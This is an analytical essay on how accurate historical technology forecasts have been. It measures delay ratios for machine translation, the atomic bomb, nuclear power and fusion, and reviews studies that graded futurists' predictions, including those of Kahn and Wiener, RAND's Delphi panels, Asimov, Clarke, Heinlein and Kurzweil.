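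Although the codebreaking analogy was wrong about what translation is, it was a useful guide to method. Tutte attacked the Tunny cipher by finding the wheel setting that best fitted a statistical bias, and a statistical translation system similarly searches for the sentence that best fits counts of words and phrases in existing texts.

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares current systems every year. In 2025 its organisers evaluated 60 systems, including large language models, and used human judges for half of the 30 language pairs. They first published an automatic ranking. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) cautioned that this ranking might favour systems that generate several translations and use a quality score to pick one, and said that the human ranking would replace it. WMT (2026) again uses human evaluation, but the conference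 does not meet until 28 October.

Specialised texts are still difficult for machine translation. *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026), from the German university FAU, describes a competition on translating scientific texts from English into Turkish. A small model with extra training for the task beat OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at correcting translations with a glossary. But the models were still well behind human experts at using terminology set by experts. The result covers only one language pair and one skill, though clients pay professional translators for that skill.

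### How late was Dostert's forecast?

Under Mullins's rules, Dostert's forecast would not be scored, because he said "may well be". Kott and Perconti would have changed this to "will be". If we use the longer of his two horizons, five years, the delay ratio depends almost entirely on what counts as success.

| Definition of success | Date | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Useful rough translation, with human correction | February 1964 | 2.0 |
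| Useful rough translation, without correction | December 1997 | 8.8 |
| Professional quality across general subjects | Not by October 2026 | At least 14.5 |

The 1964 date refers to the Air Force system. Using it is generous to Dostert, who had specified several languages in his forecast and believed that his experiment had removed the need for editing. In December 1997 the search engine AltaVista put SYSTRAN on the web as Babel Fish, a free service that gave anyone a rough translation of a page in several European languages. Babel Fish is probably the closest match to his forecast, though people had found uses for unedited output before then.

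It is harder to date when machine translation reached professional quality. In 2018 Microsoft claimed to have matched human translators on Chinese news, which would give a ratio of 12.8. Other researchers then found that judges preferred the human versions when they saw whole articles instead of single sentences. Accepting Microsoft's claim would hardly change the verdict. Dostert never promised this standard, since he had said the output might need some revision of style, as a human translator's does.

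Weaver gave no date, so his forecast has no delay ratio. He was right that machines could translate usefully, but 1947 was much too early to try, as Wiener said.

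## Nuclear energy: the bomb, cheap electricity and fusion

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, Britain's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed hopes of power from the atom as "moonshine". Twelve years later, American scientists exploded an atomic bomb, almost exactly when the project's leaders had said they probably would. Other nuclear experts later forecast electricity "too cheap to meter" and fusion power within twenty years. Nuclear electricity never became that cheap, and fusion power is now half a century late.

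### From moonshine to the bomb

Rutherford was more careful than the usual quotation suggests. Badash (1986) gives his full remark, which applied only "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". He was right on those terms. Physicists could release energy by firing charged particles at atoms, but nearly all the particles lost their energy before they hit a nucleus, so the experiments used far more energy than they released.

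*Splitting of the Atom* (1933), in the Otago Daily Times, omitted this qualification and reported only that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard also left out the qualification when he recalled the remark in *England 1933*.

Szilard was walking through London that autumn, thinking about Rutherford's remark, when he saw a possible way round the problem. The neutron, discovered the year before, has no electric charge, so it can travel through matter until it meets a nucleus. If an atom released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the number of neutrons would double at each step. About eighty doublings would reach every atom in a kilogram of uranium. But Szilard did not know which element, if any, would behave this way.

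In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons turned uranium into much lighter elements. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch realised that the nucleus was splitting in two, which they called fission. Enrico Fermi, a leading expert on neutrons, still called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and put its probability at 10%, according to If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*. Fermi produced the first chain reaction in December 1942.

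### A calculation that was wrong by a factor of 77

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that splits most readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons for a bomb to work. In early 1940 Frisch asked Rudolf Peierls, a fellow refugee at the University of Birmingham, what would happen in a lump of pure uranium-235. They calculated its critical mass, the amount at which fission produces neutrons as fast as they escape through the surface, in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*.

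They estimated that a neutron would travel 2.6 centimetres on average before splitting a nucleus. The critical radius was 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres, and a ball of uranium that size weighs about 600 grams. They suggested making a bomb of about one kilogram.

In *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Reed (2025) gives the modern figure as about 46 kilograms, 77 times Frisch and Peierls's estimate. They had overestimated how readily neutrons split the nucleus. Because mass grows with the cube of the radius, a fourfold error in the radius accounts for most of the difference. Reed nevertheless calls their analysis fundamentally sound in *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024). Their forecast that a bomb was feasible still held, because an aircraft can carry 46 kilograms as easily as one kilogram.

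The error mattered more for how quickly bombs could be produced. Frisch and Peierls thought that 100,000 tubes could separate 100 grams of uranium-235 a day by thermal diffusion. That would be enough for a one-kilogram bomb every ten days, but a 46-kilogram bomb only every fifteen months. The method also did not work with the gas they had suggested. A correct estimate in 1940 might have made the British government less interested.

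### The Manhattan Project's dates

The memorandum led the British government to set up a committee, whose report in the summer of 1941 influenced the American programme. The table compares four forecasts from the British committee and its American successors with the date of the first test, 16 July 1945. The last row instead uses the end of that month, when the uranium bomb was ready.

| Date and forecaster | Forecast | Delay ratio |
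|---|---|---|
| July 1941, British committee | Material for the first bomb by the end of 1943 | 1.6 |
| November 1941, US National Academy of Sciences | Bombs within three or four years | About 1 |
| December 1942, leaders of the Manhattan Project | A good chance of a bomb in the first half of 1945 | 1.0 |
| August 1944, the project's director, General Leslie Groves | A uranium bomb by 1 August 1945 | 1.0 |

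The last three forecasts are as good as Flowers's for Colossus, and they were about a much larger project. By December 1942 the forecasters knew that a chain reaction worked, which removed the greatest scientific doubt.

The cost forecast was far less accurate. The British committee expected a plant for separating uranium to cost about £5 million, or $20 million at the time. The American uranium plants cost about $1 billion and the whole project about $2 billion. Groves could keep to the dates because the government let him spend as much as he needed.

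Much of the money went on pursuing several methods at once. Engineers built plants for three ways of separating uranium and eventually used them in sequence, each enriching the output of the one before. They also built reactors to make plutonium, another bomb material. In July 1944 the Los Alamos laboratory found that its simple design, which fired one piece of material into another, would not work with plutonium. It kept that design for uranium and switched to a harder one for plutonium, which it tested successfully a year later. If Groves had chosen only the method that looked cheapest in 1942, a single failure could have delayed the project by years.

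The Manhattan Project inspired great faith in engineers after the war. But electricity companies had to sell the power from nuclear plants and compare its cost with that of other sources, while the army had to do neither with its bombs.

### What Strauss meant by "too cheap to meter"

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". He did not say what would generate it. The nuclear industry has since argued that he meant fusion, which joins light nuclei, not the fission used in existing power stations.

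Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, examines the dispute in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*. The claim that Strauss meant fusion rests on the opinions of his son, former staff and a biographer. Strauss championed the AEC's fusion programme, but it was still secret, so he could not have mentioned it openly.

But Wellock found nothing in Strauss's papers to support this, and the rest of the speech was about fission. Days later, reporters asked Strauss about the remark and about commercial power from "atomic piles" (fission reactors). He repeated the forecast, said the day might be "close at hand" and said he hoped to live to see it. In 1955 he called fusion a "very long range" prospect. This evidence from the time is much better than recollections from decades later, so the forecast was almost certainly about fission.

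Strauss also said he was speaking for himself and not for the AEC. He named no date, but electricity was not free when he died in 1974, and utilities still meter it.

He wrongly assumed that cheap fuel meant cheap electricity. The president of an electricity company in Cleveland called the idea "a myth" because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. Gielecki and Hewlett, in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, a 1994 article for the government's Energy Information Administration, put construction at 60–70% of the cost of a nuclear plant's electricity. Most of the expense would therefore have remained even if uranium had been free.

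People could have known in 1954 that nuclear power would not be cheap. Makhijani, a critic of nuclear power, quotes General Electric's research director, who in 1951 called it "expensive power, not cheap power." He also notes that several government and company studies had reached similar conclusions before Strauss spoke.

### A thousand reactors by 2000

Companies and governments used the AEC's forecasts of how much nuclear capacity the country would build for planning, which made them more serious than Strauss's remark. The forecasts are in gigawatts, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large reactor.

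| Forecast made | For the year | Forecast capacity (GW) | Actual capacity (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1980 | 40 | 52 |
| 1967 | 1980 | 120–170 | 52 |
| 1972 | 2000 | 825–1,500 | 98 |
| 1974 | 2000 | At least 850 | 98 |
| 1975 | 2000 | At least 625 | 98 |
| Before March 1979 | 2000 | 340 | 98 |

The AEC's 1962 forecast was too low. Then manufacturers began selling plants at fixed prices, at a large loss, and utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973. Resources for the Future's *Atomic Power Plants* describes how the AEC kept raising its forecasts, so that the high end of each range became the low end of the next. The AEC had more information in 1967 than in 1962, but its 1967 forecast for 1980 was much less accurate because it mistook a rush of orders for a lasting trend.

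The 1972 forecast was 8 to 15 times too high. By late 2003 the world had 360 gigawatts of nuclear capacity (Bodanski 2004), less than half of what the AEC had expected in the United States alone.

Slower growth in demand for electricity was probably the largest cause. Gielecki and Hewlett report that American demand grew by 8.3% a year from 1950 to 1973, but by only 2.9% a year from 1974 to 1993. Over the 27 years from 1973 to 2000, demand would grow 8.6-fold at the first rate and 2.2-fold at the second. A forecaster who assumed that the old rate would continue would have overestimated the need for power stations about fourfold, even with no mistakes about nuclear power itself.

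France also missed its forecasts by a wide margin, even though its government remained committed to nuclear power and built many reactors to standard designs. Global Chance, a French group critical of the industry, reports that planners in 1973 overestimated electricity demand in 2000 by 75%. They later projected 158 gigawatts of nuclear capacity for that year, about two and a half times what France had.

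The second cause was construction cost. Gielecki and Hewlett give figures for 75 American plants, in 1982 dollars per kilowatt and excluding interest.

| Construction began | First estimate | Final cost | Final cost ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | $298 | $623 | 2.1 |
| 1968–69 | $361 | $1,062 | 2.9 |
| 1970–71 | $404 | $1,407 | 3.5 |
| 1972–73 | $594 | $1,891 | 3.2 |
| 1974–75 | $615 | $2,346 | 3.8 |
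| 1976–77 | $794 | $2,132 | 2.7 |

Utilities raised their initial cost estimates over time, but not by enough. Even when a plant was 90% complete, they underestimated its final cost by about 14% on average. They had moved to very large plants before learning from smaller ones, and most reactors were custom-built, so building one did little to reduce the cost of the next.

Regulation also raised costs, especially after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. New safety rules forced utilities to replace equipment, and the average number of employees at a plant rose from 150 in 1977 to more than 1,000 in 1990. However, the plants begun in 1966 and 1967 cost twice their estimates, and utilities finished most of them before either accident. Some delays also had causes other than licensing. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant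 Construction Delay and Cost 6* counts 13 new operating licences in ten months of 1974, and describes utilities deliberately slowing construction because they were short of money and unsure of demand.

Forecasts of US nuclear capacity had collapsed before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which people often blame for the end of the nuclear boom. Oak Ridge National Laboratory records that the government's low estimate for 2000 fell from 850 gigawatts in 1974 to 625 a year later. According to GAO, the auditing office of Congress, official expectations before the accident implied only 340, about two-thirds of the way from 850 down to the actual 98. Utilities completed no plant ordered after 1973, and orders stopped in 1978. The accident made existing projects more expensive and probably discouraged new ones, but it cannot explain most of the shortfall from the 1974 estimate.

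### Fusion in twenty years

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be very hot, around 100 million degrees in most designs. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of electrically charged particles that no solid container can hold. Engineers must keep enough of this plasma hot and dense for long enough to get useful energy from it. A hydrogen bomb avoids this difficulty by using a fission bomb to heat the fuel, which then explodes.

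In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of the first United Nations conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that scientists would find a way to release fusion energy in a controlled manner "within the next two decades". Time's *The Atomic Future* (1955) restated this as a forecast of useful electric power by 1975. Some scientists at the conference thought he was too optimistic, but he insisted he was being conservative.

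His argument was mainly an analogy with fission. He knew of no scientific reason why controlled fusion was impossible, and pointed out that fewer than fifteen years had passed since the first fission reactor. But the success of fission was poor evidence about how long fusion would take. Fission had produced a controlled reaction in 1942, before the bomb, whereas the United States had exploded a fusion device in 1952 and nobody had a working fusion reactor. Teller wrote in *Peaceful Uses of Fusion* that releasing the energy under control had proved much harder than releasing it in an explosion.

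The delay ratio depends on which version of Bhabha's prediction we use. In his own words, the ratio is 1.8, because the JET experiment in England released a substantial amount of controlled fusion energy in 1991. If the fusion reaction must release more energy than the experimenters put into the fuel, the date is 2022 and the ratio is 3.4. For Time's version, the ratio is at least 3.6, since no fusion plant had supplied electricity by October 2026. According to Modern Power Systems, a reporter at the next conference asked Bhabha how long it would now take, and he answered, "Twenty minus two." He was keeping roughly to his original date, while later forecasters moved theirs.

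Britain briefly seemed to have made the breakthrough. In August 1957 a machine called ZETA at the Harwell laboratory produced bursts of neutrons, a possible sign of fusion. ITER's *Sixty years ago* (2018) reports that the laboratory's head, John Cockcroft, told 400 journalists in January 1958 that the neutrons had not been proved to come from fusion in the hot plasma. When the journalists pressed him, he said he was "90 percent certain" that this was their source. Newspapers reported unlimited fuel for millions of years.

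The American physicist Lyman Spitzer had pointed out that ZETA's results did not fit the theory, since five million degrees was too cool. Within four months the Harwell team admitted that the neutrons came from instabilities in the plasma. The foreword to Hendry and Lawson's *Fusion research in the UK 1945-1960* treats the affair as an example of excitement overriding judgement. Cockcroft had been 90% certain of something that had not happened, just as Fermi had earlier given only a 10% chance to something that did. One forecast from each man is too few to show that either was badly calibrated, but their expertise did not protect them from large errors.

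Fusion, like fission, was promoted for its cheap fuel, although fuel was unlikely to be the main expense in either case. In 1955 American officials gave a price of $140 a pound for heavy hydrogen, compared with $11,000 for uranium-235. In *Fusion power*, Post (1971) wrote that deuterium cost less than 1% as much as coal and that fusion could have its first applications in the 1980s.

### Was fusion late because nobody paid for it?

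Fusion researchers can answer the jokes about power that is always decades away by pointing to the funding conditions attached to a 1976 plan. *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which had taken over the AEC's research, contains five options for reaching a demonstration reactor, with dates that depend on funding.

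| Option | How the work would proceed | Demonstration reactor |
|---|---|---|
| I | Research continues at an arbitrary level of funding | Perhaps never |
| II | New projects wait until money is available | Early 21st century |
| III | New projects start when the science justifies them | 1998 |
| IV | Researchers work on many problems in parallel | Early to mid-1990s |
| V | The government meets every reasonable request at once | About 1990 |

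All-geo, a geology blog, repeats the usual argument that US spending then stayed just below the level that would eventually produce a reactor.

The claim about money is largely true. ERDA estimated that a demonstration reactor would cost roughly $15 billion from 1978 onwards, in 1978 dollars, or about $750 million a year for a reactor in 1998. The Department of Energy's magnetic fusion budget was $471 million in 1984, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. That was worth only about $300 million in 1978 dollars. By 1987 the budget had fallen to about $341 million. The American Institute of Physics reports that in 1995 a government review panel thought a demonstration reactor by about 2025 was reasonable if the money was available. But Congress cut fusion funding by 32% for 1996, according to Fusion Energy Base's *Recalling a prediction of the 1996 US fusion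 restructuring plan*.

The 1998 forecast should therefore be counted as untested, rather than as failed or correct, because its funding condition was never met. ERDA's planners also said that their dates depended on results in physics and engineering, and that moving faster could increase the risk. The funding defense doesn't apply to Bhabha, who attached no such condition to his forecast.

Some projects were funded, and they provide a better test. The government built the plan's next large machine, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, which held its plasma in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field. Its designers aimed to release as much fusion energy as they used to heat the plasma. In 1994 it produced a record of about 10.7 megawatts of fusion power from roughly 40 megawatts of heating, little more than a quarter of the target.

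The National Ignition Facility in California, which uses lasers to compress tiny fuel capsules, was similarly delayed. Its builders finished it in 2009 at a cost of about $3.5 billion and planned to achieve ignition, a self-heating fusion reaction, by the end of September 2012. In December 2022, they first got more energy out of the fuel than the lasers delivered, for a delay ratio of about 3.9. More money might have shortened the wait, but the main problem was that the fuel did not behave as their computer models predicted.

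Lack of money therefore explains well why the United States has no demonstration reactor, but it does not explain well why particular experiments fell short. The Manhattan Project had money and a working chain reaction more than two years before it tested a bomb, whereas fusion researchers in 1976 had neither the money nor a plasma that released more energy than they put in.

### Fusion's current dates

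In April 2025 the National Ignition Facility produced 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a gain of 4.13. This was a scientific success, but the lasers draw around 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot. A power station would need far more efficient lasers that could fire several times a second.

ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, is the largest magnetic fusion project. When the partners signed their agreement in 2006, they expected the first plasma in 2016. In 2024 ITER's managers presented a plan in which research starts in 2034, which would be a delay ratio of 2.8. Full operation with deuterium and tritium would start in 2039, four years later than in the previous plan. The managers blamed the pandemic and defects in major components, among other things, and asked for about €5 billion more. ITER is meant to demonstrate fusion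 on the scale of a power station, but it will not generate electricity.

Private investors have supplied much of the money that researchers used to lack. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Bringing Fusion Energy to the Grid* puts private funding at $60 million in 2001–05 and $9.8 billion in 2021–25, shared by about 55 companies by 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* gives nearly $9 billion for the later period. Public funding is less certain. Axios' *Record fusion funding lands as Trump eyes cuts* (2026) reports a proposal to cut the Department of Energy's fusion science budget from $805 million to $755 million, while China is spending at least $6.5 billion.

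The best-funded companies have missed some of their dates. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, founded in 2018 by researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, first aimed for its SPARC machine to produce net fusion energy by 2025, then moved the date to 2027. If it succeeds then, the delay ratio will be about 1.3, close to the limit of the 30% rule. Helion, in Washington state, said in 2021 that its Polaris machine would demonstrate net electricity in 2024, but Polaris only began operating in December 2024. The results Helion announced in February 2026 did not include net electricity, so its delay ratio was already at least 1.4.

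Helion has promised Microsoft electricity from 2028, and Commonwealth plans to open a power station in Virginia in the early 2030s.

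## Forecasts of the years 2000 and 2020, scored item by item

Colossus, the ACE and fusion power are famous cases, and forecasts usually become famous by being very right or very wrong. Several researchers have reduced this selection bias by grading every item on a list of forecasts. The share graded correct ranges from 7% to 89%. Some forecasters were better than others, but much of the difference comes from how the graders defined success.

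### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Herman Kahn was an American nuclear strategist who left RAND and co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional futurology. It lists a hundred technical innovations that they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century".

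Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities grade all hundred items from 1 to 5. The grades were labeled "Bingo", "Okay", "Not yet", "Oops" and "What?" (as in "What were they thinking?"). About 45 items had an average grade of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

Under this rule, an item could fail even if almost every grader agreed that it had happened. If seven graders chose "Okay" and one chose "Not yet", the average would be 2.125 and the item would fail. An item with one "Not yet" could pass only if another grader thought it remarkable enough for a "Bingo". The graders also differed greatly in how many of the innovations they thought had occurred.

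Albright sorted the items into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct. In each of the other eight fields, which included aerospace, health and defence, 50% or less were correct. One of the best-rated items was "Pervasive business use of computers", and the worst-rated was "Human hibernation for relatively extensive periods (months to years)". The experts gave almost equally bad grades to cheap defences against ballistic missiles and to nuclear explosives for digging and mining.

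Albright's explanation is that computers and communication equipment were already becoming steadily more capable and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could expect these trends to continue.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, thought Albright's grading reasonable and did not repeat it. He asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been in their forecasts. They had written that for each item one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely to happen before 2000, and that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". They may have meant that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred items to come true, or only that they thought most of them fairly likely.

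Muehlhauser used Kahn and Wiener's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, to estimate how confident they were in the first. They called the items on the second list even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If every item on the first list was more likely than that, each must have had a chance of over 83%, and Kahn and Wiener should have expected more than 83 successes instead of the about 45 they got.

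Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident. The book says it does not try to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, but he takes this to cover only its broad political and economic scenarios. That seems right, since it would be odd to call an innovation "very likely" without predicting it. He is less sure whether 45% is a bad result. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same hundred items, so there is nothing to compare it with.

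### The RAND Delphi study

Three years before Kahn and Wiener's book, RAND tried to forecast the same period by combining the opinions of many experts. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires separately and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The method avoids open debate, in which people may defer to a persuasive speaker or defend an opinion because they have stated it in public.

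Of the 82 people who took part, 42 were RAND staff or consultants. They formed six panels, which covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart. The panel on scientific breakthroughs worked as follows:

1. Members listed inventions that they thought the world urgently needed and could achieve within fifty years. This produced 49 items.
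2. They estimated the probability that each item would arrive in each of several periods. From these answers, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each person gave the item a 50% chance, and then took the median.
3. Members saw where the group agreed and disagreed. Those with unusual opinions gave their reasons.
4. Members saw the majority opinion and the minority's reasons, and answered again.

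The answers tended to converge. For correcting hereditary defects by modifying genes, the middle half of the dates ran from 1982 to 2033 in the second round and from 1990 to 2010 in the fourth. But this agreement did not show that the dates were right. The median date for using drugs to change people's personalities moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983 within about four months. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question during that time, which probably explains part of the change.

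The table compares some of the final dates with what happened. Any range in it comes from the item's place in Gordon and Helmer's lists, which are in order of median date, or from their summary of the world in 2000.

| Forecast | Median date | What happened | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communication | 1968 | 1969 | 1.25 |
| Direct links from shops to banks for checking credit and recording sales | 1974–79 | About 1979, with the first electronic card terminals | 1.0–1.5 |
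| Automatic language translators | 1971–75 | December 1997, if Babel Fish counts | 3.0–4.7 |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | No power station by October 2026 | At least 2.8 |
| Correction of some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 2000 | 2000, when doctors in Paris reported success with an immune disorder | 1.0 |
| A machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1979–2000 | Not before about 2023 | At least 1.6 |
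| A direct link between brain and computer that extends a person's intelligence | 2010 | Not by October 2026 | Over 1.3 |

These seven items can't give a success rate because they are few and were chosen deliberately. They do suggest that accuracy varied within computing, which Albright's broad category doesn't show. The experts were about right on networks that carried messages and payments, but they expected machines that could reason or handle language far too soon.

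Open Philanthropy found the phrase "high-IQ machines" in Gordon and Helmer's summary too vague to score, but the questionnaire's IQ item is more precise. It required the machine to answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. Language models that could read both text and diagrams became widely available only in 2023. A high score from such a model is hard to interpret, because its training data may have included the same or similar questions.

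The automation panel's median date for the link between brain and computer was 2010, and the science panel's was 2020. A quarter of the science panel expected it by 1990, while another quarter thought it would never happen. Implants have since allowed some paralysed people to control a computer by thought, but they do not extend intelligence as the item describes. Under the 30% rule, the automation panel's median forecast had until late 2023 to come true, and the science panel's has until 2036.

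A median date means that the typical expert thought the event as likely to come after that date as before it. So if the experts had judged the odds well, about half of the events should have happened by their median dates. Gordon and Helmer explained this, but their summary left out the uncertainty and presented even odds as firm predictions. It described 1984 as a world in which a permanent lunar base "will have been established" and automatic translating machines would help people communicate.

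The population panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, deliberately assuming slower growth than past trends would have produced. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the panel had underestimated growth since 1963 by roughly a third, even though population changes slowly and was much easier to measure than progress in automation.

### How one study found 14% and another 76%

Fye and colleagues, whose 30% rule this comparison has used so far, collected forecasts that named a year for an event. About 38–39% of those with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of those with longer horizons. Kott and Perconti note that Fye and colleagues had removed forecasts with horizons of more than twenty years as outliers.

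Mullins estimated how often blind guesses would succeed, treating each of 59 years as equally likely. A forecast with a five-year horizon has three calendar years in which to come true, so a guess would succeed about 5% of the time. A forecast with a fifteen-year horizon has nine, so a guess would succeed about 15% of the time. By this crude comparison, the short-range forecasters did much better than chance and the long-range ones did no better.

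The forecasts that Kott and Perconti assessed, made twenty years or more ahead, were far more accurate. These 81 forecasts of military technology in 2020 came from five sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten graders made 637 assessments on a scale from 0 to 1, which allowed partial credit.

| Measure of success | Result |
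|---|---|
| Average grade | 76% |
| Forecasts with a grade of at least 0.5 | 81% |
| Forecasts that pointed to a field where research had advanced and was still active | 89% |

The third measure is much too generous. It would count Bhabha's 1955 forecast of fusion within twenty years as a success, because fusion research has advanced and governments still pay for it.

The first two are more reasonable, but the grading had some weaknesses. All ten graders were civilian scientists employed by the US Army, as were Kott and Perconti, who wrote the paper. Its conclusion, that long-range forecasts can help managers decide which research to fund, suits people in their position. Nothing in the results shows that they were biased, but an outside panel would have been more convincing. When graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing grade, giving more weight to those they considered most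 expert.

The paper also appeared in 2018, so its graders were judging the forecasts about two years early. This alone should have made the forecasters look slightly worse, since more of the weapons might have arrived by 2020. It could have made them look better only if graders credited systems they expected to be finished in time.

Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' conditions, which made it impossible to tell whether the forecasters knew which of their predictions were doubtful. One of them, Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, had discussed his uncertainties at length. His prediction that neither aircraft nor ground vehicles would carry laser weapons by 2020 contradicted the prediction in two other sources of an airborne laser that could destroy aircraft. A general reading these forecasts in 2000 could not have known that about three-quarters of the whole list would prove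 right, or which forecasts those would be.

Both studies can still be right because they define a successful forecast differently. Suppose that in 2000 someone forecasts ten new weapons for 2020. Seven arrive between 2003 and 2012, one arrives in 2018 and two never appear. Kott and Perconti would score the forecasts 80% correct, since eight of the ten weapons exist by 2020. Fye and colleagues would score them 10% correct, since the 30% rule requires each weapon to arrive between 2014 and 2026, and only the 2018 weapon does.

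Some items on Kott and Perconti's list were also easy. One 1996 forecast was for a stealthy cruise missile, but the US Air Force had received its first ones around 1990. Another, from O'Hanlon's book, was that tanks would fire laser-guided munitions, which Soviet tanks had been able to do since the 1980s. Both count as correct under a rule that accepts anything available in a developed country by 2020.

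The 76% figure, though probably somewhat too high, is more relevant to predicting whether a technology will exist by a certain year, while the 14% figure is more relevant to predicting when it will arrive. Darwin's forecast of three years for the ACE and Bhabha's of twenty years for fusion were about timing, which is harder to predict.

Kott and Perconti's most useful finding is probably the difference in scores between subjects, because all the forecasts were graded the same way. The 38 forecasts about sensing, communication, command and cyber warfare averaged 87%, compared with 65% for the 43 about weapons, armour and vehicles. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance, and it resembles the one Albright found among forecasts made a generation earlier. Kott and Perconti say the reasons are far from obvious, but suggest that some of the technologies may have been more mature than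 others.

They also cite a smaller study of 18 forecasts about mental health care in the United States, made in 1981 for 2011. Thirteen (72%) proved correct. Half of the 18 were predictions that something would not happen, which are often safer to make.

### Asimov, Clarke, Heinlein and Kurzweil

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to test the common view that nobody can say anything useful about the distant future. As he explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), he asked Arb Research to grade the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose the three writers because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction, not for their accuracy.

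Arb's researchers searched 475 files, containing about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and hired people to grade the predictions they found. They also rated each prediction's difficulty, from what everyone already knew to what no existing trend suggested. The table covers predictions made thirty or more years ahead. The first success rate leaves out ambiguous cases and near misses, as Karnofsky does, and the second counts them as wrong.

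| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Success rate without these | Success rate with these as wrong | Success rate for difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% (1 of 17) |

Karnofsky finds Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad. In 1964, for example, Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use their telephone screens for "studying documents and photographs and reading passages from books". He also predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. In 1949, Clarke expected robot explorers to be scattered all over Mars by 1983.

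Karnofsky concludes that the three were neither oracles nor clueless, and he applies the same reasoning to Kahn and Wiener. He thinks Muehlhauser showed that they were overconfident, but that overconfident people can still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true.

That distinction is sound, but the grading behind it is less solid than it looks in the table. Most of the predictions had no date, and Arb usually gave these the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. They therefore can't show that a writer was wrong about timing. Some of the entries that Arb marked as correct are hardly predictions. One is a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting, and another is a statement that computers "may well" help people to be more creative.

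Arb offered to pay readers who found mistakes, and some did. Heinlein had predicted that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb had marked this correct, apparently because autopilots exist. After a reader of Karnofsky's essay objected, Arb's data collector agreed to change the grade to ambiguous, although the reader thought the prediction was a complete miss. Another reader doubted that the Big Three were a neutral choice, because writers whose ideas about the future aged badly may be less likely to be considered classic authors.

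A success rate also depends heavily on how bold the predictions are. By 2022, the American economist Bryan Caplan had reported winning all 23 of his settled public bets, largely by betting against people who expected dramatic changes. Some of these cautious bets were close, such as his 2008 bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020. Britain left on 31 January 2020. Caplan's record shows that he is good at choosing which claims to bet against, but not that he could have predicted the smartphone.

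The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, by contrast, is known for bold predictions of rapid technological change. One of his business partners has claimed that 86% of 147 Kurzweil predictions were right, counting 115 as correct and another 12 as correct to within a year or two. A software engineer then graded the Wikipedia list that the partner had cited. He read each prediction literally and judged that 4 of the 59 he could grade, or 7%, had come true. For example, he marked Kurzweil wrong for predicting that telephones would translate conversations by the early 2000s.

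Volunteers had also graded the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. On the predictions for 2009, they gave about as many verdicts of "true" or "weakly true" as of "false" or "weakly false". On those for 2019, the false verdicts outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. Based on these results, Karnofsky describes Kurzweil's record as somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". The engineer who arrived at 7% objected that this was far too kind, partly because of how the verdicts had been added up.

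| Method for the 2019 predictions | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Count every volunteer's verdict | 12% | 52% |
| Average the verdicts on each prediction, then round to the nearest grade | 3% (3 of 105) | 30% (32 of 105) |

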